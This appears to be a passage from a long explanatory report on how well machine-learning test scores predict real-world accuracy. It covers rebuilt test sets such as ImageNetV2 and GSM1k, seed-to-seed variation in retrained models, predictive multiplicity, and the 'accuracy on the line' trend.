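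Reweighting the new images by the 40-vote frequencies cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes still give noisy frequencies, and estimating the true ones with a statistical model reduced the drop to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. By this estimate, about 8 of the 11.7 points came from harder images that the matching had let in. The slope of the fitted line fell from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09.

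The estimate of 3.6 remaining points depends on the statistical model being roughly right, and could be too high. The correction does not account for some workers selecting images more readily than others. The original images had also passed two rounds of judging several years apart, while the replacements had passed only one. The remaining gap could reflect a real difference in distribution, some adaptivity, or more bias of this kind.

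The models do get more of the new ImageNet pictures wrong, even though those pictures are correctly labelled. But most of the 11-point drop in accuracy came from a difference in image quality that people can measure if they collect enough votes. This correction applies only to ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 team matched images by keyword, which involves no noisy votes, so the drop there needs another explanation.

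### Testing reuse on its own

A cleaner test of overfitting would use cases from the original collection that nobody had seen. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 1994, nearly allows this. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) worked out the original processing steps and rebuilt the missing digits from the source archive.

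Error rates were consistently slightly higher on the rebuilt digits than on the original ones. LeNet-5, a classic network, rose from 0.82% to 1.08%, and the best model tested rose from 0.24% to 0.32%. Both increases are about a third in relative terms but less than 0.3 percentage points. The ranking of the models was almost unchanged, and the best model remained first.

Yadav and Bottou explain why model rankings stay reliable longer than absolute scores when a test set is reused. When two models are tested on the same digits, the choice of digits affects both in much the same way, and only the digits on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose one model gets 200 of 10,000 digits wrong and another gets 170 wrong, with 40 digits that only the first gets wrong and 10 that only the second does. The second model's lead would remain statistically significant even if it were one of 4,545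 such comparisons. But after just 50 experiments on the same test set, the margin of error on the first model's 2% error rate is half a percentage point, which is more than the 0.3-point difference between the models.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, runs a similar experiment in each one by dividing the test set into a public part, on which entrants see their scores throughout, and a private part, which decides the winner. When the division is random, there is no distribution gap, and any systematic difference between the two scores is due to adaptivity. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 entries. It found little sign of overfitting, with an effect typically below 1 point of accuracy even among the top entries.

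Some of the exceptions were contests with tiny test sets, including one with 400 public and 100 private examples. In others the test data wasn't split randomly; the organisers of a contest on brain recordings, for example, split it by person. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than reuse of test sets, and Yadav and Bottou say much the same. These studies also make the loophole in the ImageNet argument less worrying, since a constant inflation of 10 points would be very unlike anything seen on Kaggle or MNIST.

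### New arithmetic problems for language models

Language models learn from text collected across the internet, which may include the test questions. This risk was a minor concern in the image studies. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, checked for it with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of a popular test called GSM8k, all written by people without help from a language model.

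The team worked to match the difficulty of the old problems. They asked for new problems with the same spread of solution steps, and dropped some so that the answers were similar in size. People who were shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, when chance would give 20%. Under time pressure, other volunteers solved slightly more of the new problems than the old. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8k came out, scored about the same on both sets, which suggests that the new problems are not harder for models either.

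Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new GSM1k problems than on GSM8k, and the losses clustered by model family. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and of the French company Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k, while the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. So the result from the image test sets, where all models lost about the same amount and kept their ranking, does not fully carry over. Two models with the same GSM8k score could differ by several points on problems neither had seen.

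Leaked questions are only part of the reason for the drops in accuracy. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k tended to show larger drops, as they would if they had memorised some of it, but the relationship was loose. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8k problems in the training data. One of the models with the largest drops gave the test text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on data resembling the test, or picked the version of a model that scored best on it. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a large drop did not mean that a model had only memorised answers.

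These results cover models the team tested by July 2024, and the image replications used models from 2018 or earlier. Recht and colleagues published their new images, and Zhang and colleagues committed to publishing GSM1k by June 2025. Later models may train on public tests, which is one reason OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. Neither kind of rebuilt test can therefore simply be rerun to check the models of 2026. A high score on GSM1k today is weaker evidence than it was in 2024, and repeating the check properly requires writing new problems.

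### A careful copy and a new source

The replication closest to deployment tests reading comprehension. In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a model reads a Wikipedia passage and answers a question by selecting words from it. Its F1 score, from 0 to 100, measures how much those words overlap with a correct answer. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets with one procedure, changing only the source of the passages, and scored more than 100 existing models on them.

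The models' scores on new Wikipedia passages differed from their old scores by 1.5 points on average. Their scores fell by 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon product reviews. Miller and colleagues also answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500. Their own scores fell by 0.1 points on the *New York Times* articles, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon, so harder questions can explain only a small part of the models' losses on Reddit and Amazon.

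Here the copy barely lowered accuracy but the change of source did, whereas on ImageNet accuracy fell 11 points even on the copy. The size of the drop on a rebuilt test evidently depends on how people select the cases, and deployment has no equivalent step. For example, nobody removes blurred or half-hidden objects from a delivery van's camera images before they reach the model. Recht and colleagues note that they could have assembled an even harder ImageNet set from the same pool, using only correct pictures that more than half of the workers had ticked. They had already built another set on which accuracy rose. The 11-point drop is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for what a user should expect.

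## Retraining the same model and comparing the copies

Most published accuracy figures come from a single training run. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, and a number called the random seed determines both. Retraining on the same data with a different seed produces a different copy of the model, usually with almost the same held-out score, but the copies may perform very differently on data from another source.

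D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. Some of those models may fail in deployment, and a developer who looks only at held-out scores can't tell whether the model they have is one of them.

### Forecasting from an epidemic's first weeks

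Their simplest example is a simulated epidemic. The forecasting model has two unknown numbers: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days they stay infectious. In a population of N people, of whom S are still susceptible and I are infectious, the number of infections changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D

At the start of an epidemic, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this growth rate, but many pairs of β and D produce the same rate.

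Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days fits that rate, and so does a β of 2.2 with a D of half a day. In this model, the largest share of the population infected at any one time is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R is β times D. The ten-day disease has an R of 3, so infections peak at 30% of the population, or about 300,000 people in a city of a million. The half-day disease has an R of 1.1, so infections peak at 0.4%, or about 4,000 people in the same city.

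D'Amour and colleagues likewise found that models that fitted the early data identically gave forecasts of the peak that differed by orders of magnitude. The starting value of D in the fitting procedure determined the forecast. The simulated data came from the same equations as the model, so the failure was not caused by choosing the wrong kind of model. Epidemiologists solve this problem by narrowing down D with outside information, such as studies of how long patients carry a virus.

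### How the experiments work

Because nobody can list all the equally good versions of a large neural network, D'Amour and colleagues sample them by training several copies that differ only in an arbitrary choice, most often the random seed. They confirm that the copies have nearly equal held-out scores, then compare them on stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary held-out test does not. A stress test may score groups within the test set separately, use data from a changed distribution, or alter an input in a way that should not affect the answer.

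Researchers look for differences between copies because the average score can also fall for a reason that affects every copy. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the surgeons' judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the photographs. The most accurate model for such photographs has to use the marks, so every well-trained copy should get worse when they are absent. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Retraining with a new seed can't fix it, and a model that ignores the marks will score lower on the original test.

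In an underspecified task, some of the equally accurate copies perform better than others on data unlike the held-out test set, so a developer could improve performance in deployment without losing held-out accuracy. Finding those copies is difficult because it requires a test or a training constraint that reflects the conditions of deployment.

### Image classifiers

The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. They also made 30 copies of a larger model, BiT. These all started from one network pre-trained on a much bigger image collection and differed only in how the final training stage began. The stress tests used ImageNet pictures with strong artificial corruptions and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

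| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

A standard deviation of 2.4 points implies that the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about 11 points apart on pixelated images, if their scores follow a normal curve. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was little help in predicting its accuracy on corrupted ones. But average accuracy was 56 points lower on pixelated images than on ordinary ones, and most of that drop was common to all the copies, so even the best seed would have recovered only a small part of it.

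Some of the variation in any such experiment comes from the test set. Two copies that are equally accurate over a whole distribution will make mistakes on different images, so their scores on 10,000 images will differ slightly. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, worked out how to remove this noise. Let pᵢ be the share of copies that get image i wrong. If each copy's mistakes on different images are independent, the variance in test error across copies is

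(1/n²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Any variance beyond what the formula predicts shows that some copies are better than others. Across 60,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 network, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.149 points, and the formula predicts 0.145. Jordan estimated the real differences in accuracy at 0.033 points. When he split the test set in two, the quarter of copies with the best scores on one half beat the average on the other half by 0.02 points. Rerunning training to get a better test score is therefore almost useless for a network like this.

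Dataset shift made the real differences between copies larger. For 1,000 copies of a smaller ImageNet network, Jordan estimated their standard deviation at 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet, 0.071 on ImageNetV2, 0.18 on ObjectNet and 0.26 on a set of sketches. With a standard deviation of 0.26, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically differ by more than a point on sketches. Copies that did well on one shifted set did not generally do well on the others. The only sizable correlation was between two sets that both contain many drawings, so the experiment gave no evidence that any copy was robust to shift in general.

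Jordan describes the cause as unknown, but his results fit an earlier theory in which a network's answers depend more on its starting weights when the inputs are unlike anything in training. Fixing the seed would not make the result less arbitrary. When he changed a single starting weight by 0.1%, the resulting copies disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for copies trained from different seeds.

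Other properties of a network can vary much more than its accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) is about proofs that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer. Across ten seeds, the share of inputs with such a proof had a standard deviation of 28.8 points and a range of 83, so a proof for one copy is evidence about that copy only.

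### Medical images, patient records and genetic scores

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting weights for the final training stage. The copies' AUROCs varied more on a type of camera absent from training than on the ordinary test set. A comparison that accounted for the smaller number of images from the new camera (287, against 3,712 in the ordinary test set) still found a difference in variation (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four camera types used in training but clearly different calibration on the new one, so a clinic using the new camera would have received different risk estimates depending on which copy it had.

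The evidence from skin photographs is weak. D'Amour and colleagues scored ten copies of a skin-condition classifier separately on four skin types, and the scores varied more than expected by chance only on type IV (p = 0.03). The p-values for types II, III and V were 0.29, 0.54 and 0.42. If all the variation were due to chance, at least one of four independent tests would give a p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

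Their study of patient records tested a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They trained 15 copies, using five seeds for each of three network designs. The copies' scores on the main measure, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value across thresholds, ranged from 34.6 to 36.6. Hospitals order blood tests in patterns that depend on staffing and ward rounds as well as on how ill a patient is. To test how much the copies relied on these patterns, the team shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not needed to diagnose kidney injury.

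When the patients' records were altered, the copies' scores became lower and more spread out. Two copies with the same design but different seeds also changed their decisions mostly at different points in the records. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day scored just as well on held-out data, which suggests that the models didn't need to rely on it. The alterations were artificial, though, and the tests removed from the records also carried some real information about patients' health. The results show that the copies used the records differently, but not how they would perform at another hospital.

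Underspecification also occurs in linear models, such as genetic risk scores, which add up the effects of many genetic variants. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so a score can use almost any variant from a cluster with little effect on its accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants. The scores' accuracy was about equal for British participants in a large health database but varied far more for the other participants. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.14. A standard rule for choosing variants did no better than random choice in the second group.

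### Language models

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pre-trained network and differed only in the last layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy on the ordinary test ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, but their accuracy on a test of grammar varied widely.

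McCoy and colleagues then used sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies only on shared words will predict that it does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66% across the copies, where guessing would give 50%. The ordinary test contained too few such pairs to distinguish a copy that always used the shortcut from one that often avoided it. The instability was confined to particular constructions, and the copies behaved fairly consistently in five of the stress test's six main categories.

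D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT and also varied the seed for pre-training, the earlier training on general text. They trained five networks from scratch and adapted each one 20 times. Both stages affected the stress-test results. In a separate task, the copies had to identify which person in a sentence a pronoun referred to, and all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. Yet the correlation between their choices and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Accuracy on the ordinary test hardly predicted how strongly a copy relied on gender, so relying on the stereotype was not necessary for a high score.

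A stress-test result therefore supports claims only about the copy that was tested, so a developer who retrains the model needs to run the test again.

### Speech recognition in 2026

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a similar pattern in a modern speech recogniser. They further trained Granite-Speech-2B, a language model that takes audio as input, on 460 hours of clearly recorded audiobooks. They did this six times, each with a different seed. Speech recognisers are usually judged by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

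On held-out audiobooks, the six copies' error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another, but on Common Voice, a public collection of recordings from many speakers, they differed by up to 8.57 points. A developer who chose the copy with the lowest error on the audiobooks would have picked the one with the highest error on Common Voice. The gap was smaller for a version of the model with a decoder (the part that produces the text) four times as large. Its three copies differed by 0.06 points on the audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

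All the copies started from identical weights, so the seed could affect them only through the order of the data and through dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Most of the variation remained when dropout was turned off. The copies also varied more on hard audiobooks than on easy ones, so the difficulty of the recordings explains some of the extra variation on Common Voice. Relative to the average error rate, the standard deviation was 1.1% on easy audiobooks, 4.7% on hard ones and 18.6% on Common Voice.

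Ginjala and colleagues mainly studied how evenly errors fell across groups of speakers. They compared the effects of the seed and audio compression, a design choice they expected to matter. The seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the error gap between ethnic groups, and compression accounted for 8%. For gaps by age and gender, compression accounted for around 90%. Error rates for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.7 points across the six seeds. The usual confidence interval for one run was only 1.8 points wide because it includes uncertainty from the choice of test recordings but not from the choice of seed.

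Increasing the training data from 460 to 960 hours, with more varied recordings, reduced these effects. The seed produced more variation than compression did on 23 of 30 fairness measures at 460 hours, and on six at 960 hours. To detect a difference of 0.5 between two systems in the ratio of the highest to the lowest ethnic-group error rate, a team would need five runs of each system at 460 hours and one at 960.

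The variety of the recordings may have mattered more than their quantity. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings increased the seed effect by 37%, but the experiment designed to separate the effects of variety and quantity was inconclusive. The study covers English and one family of models, and it estimates variation from only six copies.

### Where the copies varied about equally

Koh and colleagues found evidence in the other direction with WILDS, their collection of real shifts. They trained at least three copies of a standard model for each dataset. The standard deviation across copies averaged 2.0 points in-distribution and 2.6 points out-of-distribution, excluding two datasets where they measured field performance on a small subgroup. They considered these figures comparable, and noted that their results don't establish when underspecification becomes a serious problem.

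Performance still fell on every dataset. On photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, for example, the average score dropped from 47.0 on familiar cameras to 31.0 on cameras new to the model, with standard deviations of about 1.4 and 1.3 points respectively. All the copies lost roughly the same amount, as they would in a structural failure. Agreement among copies is therefore no reason to expect them to do well in deployment.

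Koh and colleagues suggest that the copies varied less than in earlier studies because the training data came from several domains and they chose models using a validation set from additional domains. Varied training data could favour features that work in many places, and the 960-hour speech experiment is consistent with this. But three copies give only a rough estimate of variation, and the in-distribution scores in WILDS were not always close. For models trained on tissue slides from several hospitals, the standard deviation across copies was 5.2 points on slides from those hospitals and 6.4 on slides from a new one. Testing D'Amour and colleagues' claim requires copies with nearly equal held-out scores, so this dataset doesn't test it cleanly.

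*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined methods for estimating how uncertain a language model's answers are. The results varied more between seeds under larger shifts, but the overall pattern of deterioration stayed the same. Copies of one model can also vary even when there is a steady trend across many different models, since designs usually differ far more in held-out accuracy than copies of one design do.

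### Different answers for the same person

Equally accurate models can also disagree about individuals without any dataset shift. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this predictive multiplicity and illustrate it with 100 cases in four groups of 25. No linear classifier can get all four groups right, but four different ones each get three right, so each is 75% accurate. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, and on every case at least one of the four disagrees with the others.

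Marx and colleagues define two measures relative to the model a developer plans to use. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer switched to one other model of nearly equal accuracy. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one such model gives a different prediction. On a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, a linear model only 1% less accurate than the best one changed the predictions for more than 17% of people. Across all models within that 1%, ambiguity was 44%. These figures come from a deliberate search for conflicting models, so ordinary retraining would probably produce fewer conflicts.

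High accuracy limits how much two models can disagree. On a yes-or-no question, they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each 98% accurate can disagree on at most 4% of cases, while two that are each 75% accurate can disagree on half, as in the example.

In medicine, even copies that differ only in the seed can disagree often. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of four network designs on each of five kinds of medical image. Nearly all the copies had accuracy that was not significantly different from that of the best copy in their group of 50. Yet the share of test cases on which the copies disagreed ranged from 1.2%, for one network on blood-cell images, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasounds.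 A case counted as a disagreement if even one of the 50 copies differed from the rest.

A hospital can run several copies of the model and send the cases on which they disagree to a doctor. Lockfisch and colleagues found that this improved accuracy and consistency on the remaining cases. It can't catch cases that every copy gets wrong, and their data included some. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, recommend that developers retrain their models to find people with conflicting predictions and tell the organisations using the system about them. The method needs no assumptions about the type of model, so it is practical even for an auditor.

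### Comparing two models

If a study reports only one training run per method, a lucky seed may look like a better method. D'Amour and colleagues tested five copies of BERT, differing only in their pre-training seed, on a public benchmark of social stereotypes. The copies' scores spanned 3.35 points, a wider range than that of the top six models on the leaderboard, even though those models differed in size, design and training data.

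Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, calculated how large a difference between methods has to be. For medical image segmentation, where a model outlines an organ or tumour, they replaced the usual squared standard error of the difference between methods A and B with

SE² + δ_A² + δ_B²

where δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations across seeds. A larger test set shrinks the SE term and leaves the other two unchanged. If both are 1 point, a method needs a lead of about 2.3 points to keep the chance of a false claim below 5%, even with an unlimited test set. With test sets of realistic size, Sanchez and colleagues found that a lead of more than 3 points was necessary, for classification as well as segmentation. With fewer than 300 test cases, even a 6-point lead in classification accuracy was not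 safe.

These thresholds may be too high. The figure of 1 point comes from studies with 16 to 188 test cases, and Jordan's analysis shows that variation on small test sets overstates the real differences between copies. Some of the variation that Sanchez and colleagues add may therefore be sampling error that the SE term already includes. They acknowledge that their results may overstate the problem for large test sets, although differences within subgroups of patients could remain substantial.

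Teams can measure the variation between training runs on their own task by rerunning the same recipe with new seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) did this for a language model and found that the variation was about twice as large as the sampling error usually reported. How much this variation matters depends on the claim. A hospital choosing between two finished models doesn't need to allow for variation between seeds, because it can compare those two copies directly on its own cases. If the supplier later retrains the chosen model, the hospital will have to repeat the comparison.

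## Whether a higher test score predicts a higher field score

A hospital with no labelled cases has to choose between models by their published test scores. Those scores can be poor forecasts of field accuracy and still be useful, as long as they rank the models correctly. An assurance claim, such as an error rate of at most 5%, also requires a good estimate of field accuracy itself.

In the delivery van example, a model with a higher test score can have a lower field score. The original camera model scores 96.6% on the test set and 84% in the vans. Suppose a second model is right on 95% of day images and 60% of night images. It scores 93.3% on the test set and 77.5% in the vans, so the test overstates both models' field accuracy but ranks them correctly. A third model is right on 97% of day images and 84% of night images. It scores a quarter of a point lower than the original model on the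 test set but 6.5 points higher in the vans.

### Accuracy on the line

On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, every model lost accuracy but the ranking hardly changed. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) investigated how far that pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's score on held-out data from its training source against its score on data from a shifted source.

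Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so any trend curves among the best models. The team therefore rescaled both axes with the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard normal distribution below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes about 3. On many shifts, the models' rescaled scores lay close to a straight line. Each R² value below is the share of the variation in rescaled field scores that the line accounts for.

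| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.1) | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, images from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set (ImageNetV2) | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst region, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks pre-trained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
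| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line relating test accuracy to field accuracy, but not off it. The line differed from the diagonal where the two scores are equal, so a developer can't assume that field accuracy will equal test accuracy. Finding the line's slope and height normally requires testing several models on labelled field data, although *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate them without field labels.

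Miller and colleagues also describe a simple setting in which a line has to appear. Cases from two classes cluster around two centres, with equal spread in every direction. In the field, the distance between the centres changes by a factor α and the spread by a factor γ, and the centres also move in a random direction. For any linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction,

Φ⁻¹(field accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(test accuracy)

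When α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% test accuracy has 87.5% field accuracy, and one with 80% test accuracy has 72%. The random movement has little effect when there are many features, because a random direction is then almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the direction the classifier uses.

The derivation requires the spread to keep its shape, and the team tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images, but 0.44 when it was independent from pixel to pixel.

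Test scores failed most clearly to predict field scores on Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue slides from several hospitals. Models that scored 95% on slides from hospitals seen in training scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

### Effective robustness

If most models lie on a line relating test accuracy to field accuracy, a new training method can raise field accuracy just by raising test accuracy. To find out whether a method does more than that, researchers measure effective robustness, which is a model's field accuracy minus the accuracy the line predicts from its test score. The best ImageNet model, for example, scored 0.4 points above the line's prediction on the rebuilt test set.

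Few interventions raise field accuracy much beyond what test accuracy predicts. Miller and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a wide range of methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary training on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and the satellite images. Pre-training on other data sometimes helps. On the wildlife photographs, the line relating test accuracy to field accuracy was different for networks pre-trained on ImageNet than for those trained from scratch, but on the satellite images both kinds followed the same line.

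ImageNet networks also deviated from the linear trend when the team tested them on CIFAR-10 classes without any CIFAR-10 training. They still scored lower on the rebuilt test set than on the old one, but the gap was smaller than usual. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from fitting the source of the training data, and part from images that are harder for current networks.

A model's effective robustness can rise while its accuracy falls. If coin tosses replaced half the answers of the model above, which has a test accuracy of 95% and a field accuracy of 87.5%, it would score 72.5% on the test and 68.8% in the field. The line predicts a field accuracy of 66.2% for that test score, so the model would gain 2.5 points of effective robustness while getting much worse in both settings. Buyers should therefore compare models by field accuracy, and use effective robustness only to judge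 what a training method contributes.

### Where better test scores go with worse field scores

On Camelyon17, some of the scatter masks a negative correlation between test and field accuracy. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks that the WILDS team had trained with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data and with ten seeds, to obtain 1,000 models. Among models built on the same network, higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals tended to accompany lower accuracy at the new one.

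The differences in test accuracy were small, so the team trained another 24,000 last layers with a penalty that pushed them to use different features. These layers covered a wider range of scores and made the falling trend obvious. They also showed a rising trend, which suggests that field accuracy rises with test accuracy up to a point and then declines.

Earlier studies could easily have missed the falling trends. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the models trained for ten passes, with all ten networks together, the trends vanished. The plot showed a vertical band of models with nearly equal test scores and very different field scores. A study that keeps only models with excellent test scores can also miss the trends, because it excludes the models that might have traded test accuracy for field accuracy.

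The team found inverse patterns of varying strength on four of five further datasets. The trade-off was clear for bird photographs whose backgrounds were artificially swapped between training and test, and for research abstracts from later years that a model sorted by subject. On school yearbook portraits it was slight and appeared only among the most accurate models. For predictions of hospital readmission, test and field performance mostly rose together. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common inverse patterns are. Many of the patterns they found appear between stages of one model's training, so these matter most to a developer deciding when to stop training.

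Errors in the training labels can also reverse the ranking. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained over 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world served as a shortcut to the label. They gave each training label a 50% chance of corruption. Among networks that had memorised all the labels, including the wrong ones, higher test accuracy went with lower field accuracy. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when networks did not completely fit the noisy labels, for instance because the team stopped training early.

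To memorise a wrong label, a network must put weight on features irrelevant to the task. Each weight may be too small to matter on familiar data, but a shift can move many of these features at once. If a network gives 100 irrelevant features a weight of 0.1 each, and a shift lowers each feature by 0.5, its score for the correct class falls by 5. In a linear simulation with noisy labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger training sets raised test accuracy but lowered field accuracy.

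A 50% corruption rate is extreme, and in a separate experiment with coloured digits the correlation stayed positive at low noise levels. Still, the result at 50% is a reason to check label quality before relying on a test ranking, especially for large networks that can fit every training example.

### What a line can hide

A positive correlation between test accuracy and field accuracy does not show that models avoid shortcuts. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that a benchmark can test for shortcuts only if its shifted data make them harmful. Relying on a shortcut then raises test accuracy and lowers field accuracy, so the two should not have a strong positive correlation. Most leading benchmarks do have this correlation, and the paper concludes that these benchmarks are poor tests of robustness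 to shortcuts.

Despite this criticism, the line can still be used to predict field scores under shifts like those in the benchmarks. If cows in deployment images still stand on grass, a model that uses the grass to recognize them will rank well both on the test set and in deployment. But its high rank is not evidence of how well it will do on farms where the cows stand on sand.

A benchmark can also contain harmful shortcuts that don't affect the overall trend. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to recognise whether an image showed any abnormality. On 71,433 images from a fifth collection, the correlation between the models' test and field accuracy was 0.86. The team then searched for images on which the correlation was as low as possible,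 and found a subset of 55,000 (77% of the total) where it was −0.60.

Both figures can be true because the remaining 23% of images largely determine the overall trend. A model with a higher test score can be 1 point less accurate on the large subset and still be more accurate overall if it is about 3.4 points more accurate on the rest.

A search for negative correlations might find them by chance, so the team chose the images using one group of models and measured the correlation on another. The negative trend weakened but persisted when the two groups came from different families of network. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the search had not simply collected hard or mislabelled images.

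The subsets ranged from about half of a set of online comments to 6% of a set of sketches. A correlation also gives only the direction of a trend, so a consistent loss of a fraction of a point would be enough to make it negative. Still, Salaudeen and colleagues report that X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. A clinic that treats many such patients could choose the wrong model by following the overall ranking.

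In tabular data, a linear relationship between test and field scores can come from models that have learned nothing. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether a US worker earns more than $50,000 a year. They turned each worker's record into a sentence, used a language model to convert the sentence into numbers, and trained the classifiers on those numbers. Some of the classifiers gave the same answer for every worker.

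The accuracy of a classifier that gives every worker the same answer is the share of workers for whom that answer is correct. If 60% of workers in one state and 75% in another earn less than $50,000, every model that always predicts the lower bracket scores exactly 60% in the first state and 75% in the second, so all these collapsed models share the same point on the plot. A line drawn from that point to a cluster of working models can have a high R², even if test scores do not predict field scores among the working models. Mattioli and colleagues, who evaluated 4,615 configurations, found that collapsed models could inflate the correlation in this way. Researchers can catch the problem if they check that each model predicts both classes before fitting a line.

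### Why retrained copies can still diverge

A line with an R² of 0.99 can be compatible with the large field differences that D'Amour and colleagues found between copies with equal test scores. R² depends on how widely the models are spread, so a line fitted to models tens of points apart can have a high R² and still leave enough scatter to make the order of the leading models unpredictable.

The table is for an idealised case in which about two-thirds of the models have test accuracies between 56% and 94%, the line has a slope of 1 on the probit scale, and the models are normally distributed around it. It gives the chance that, of two models, the one with the higher test score also does better in the field when the other scores 80% on the test.

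| Lead on the test | R² = 0.995 | R² = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 point | 70% | 54% |
| 5 points | over 99% | 70% |

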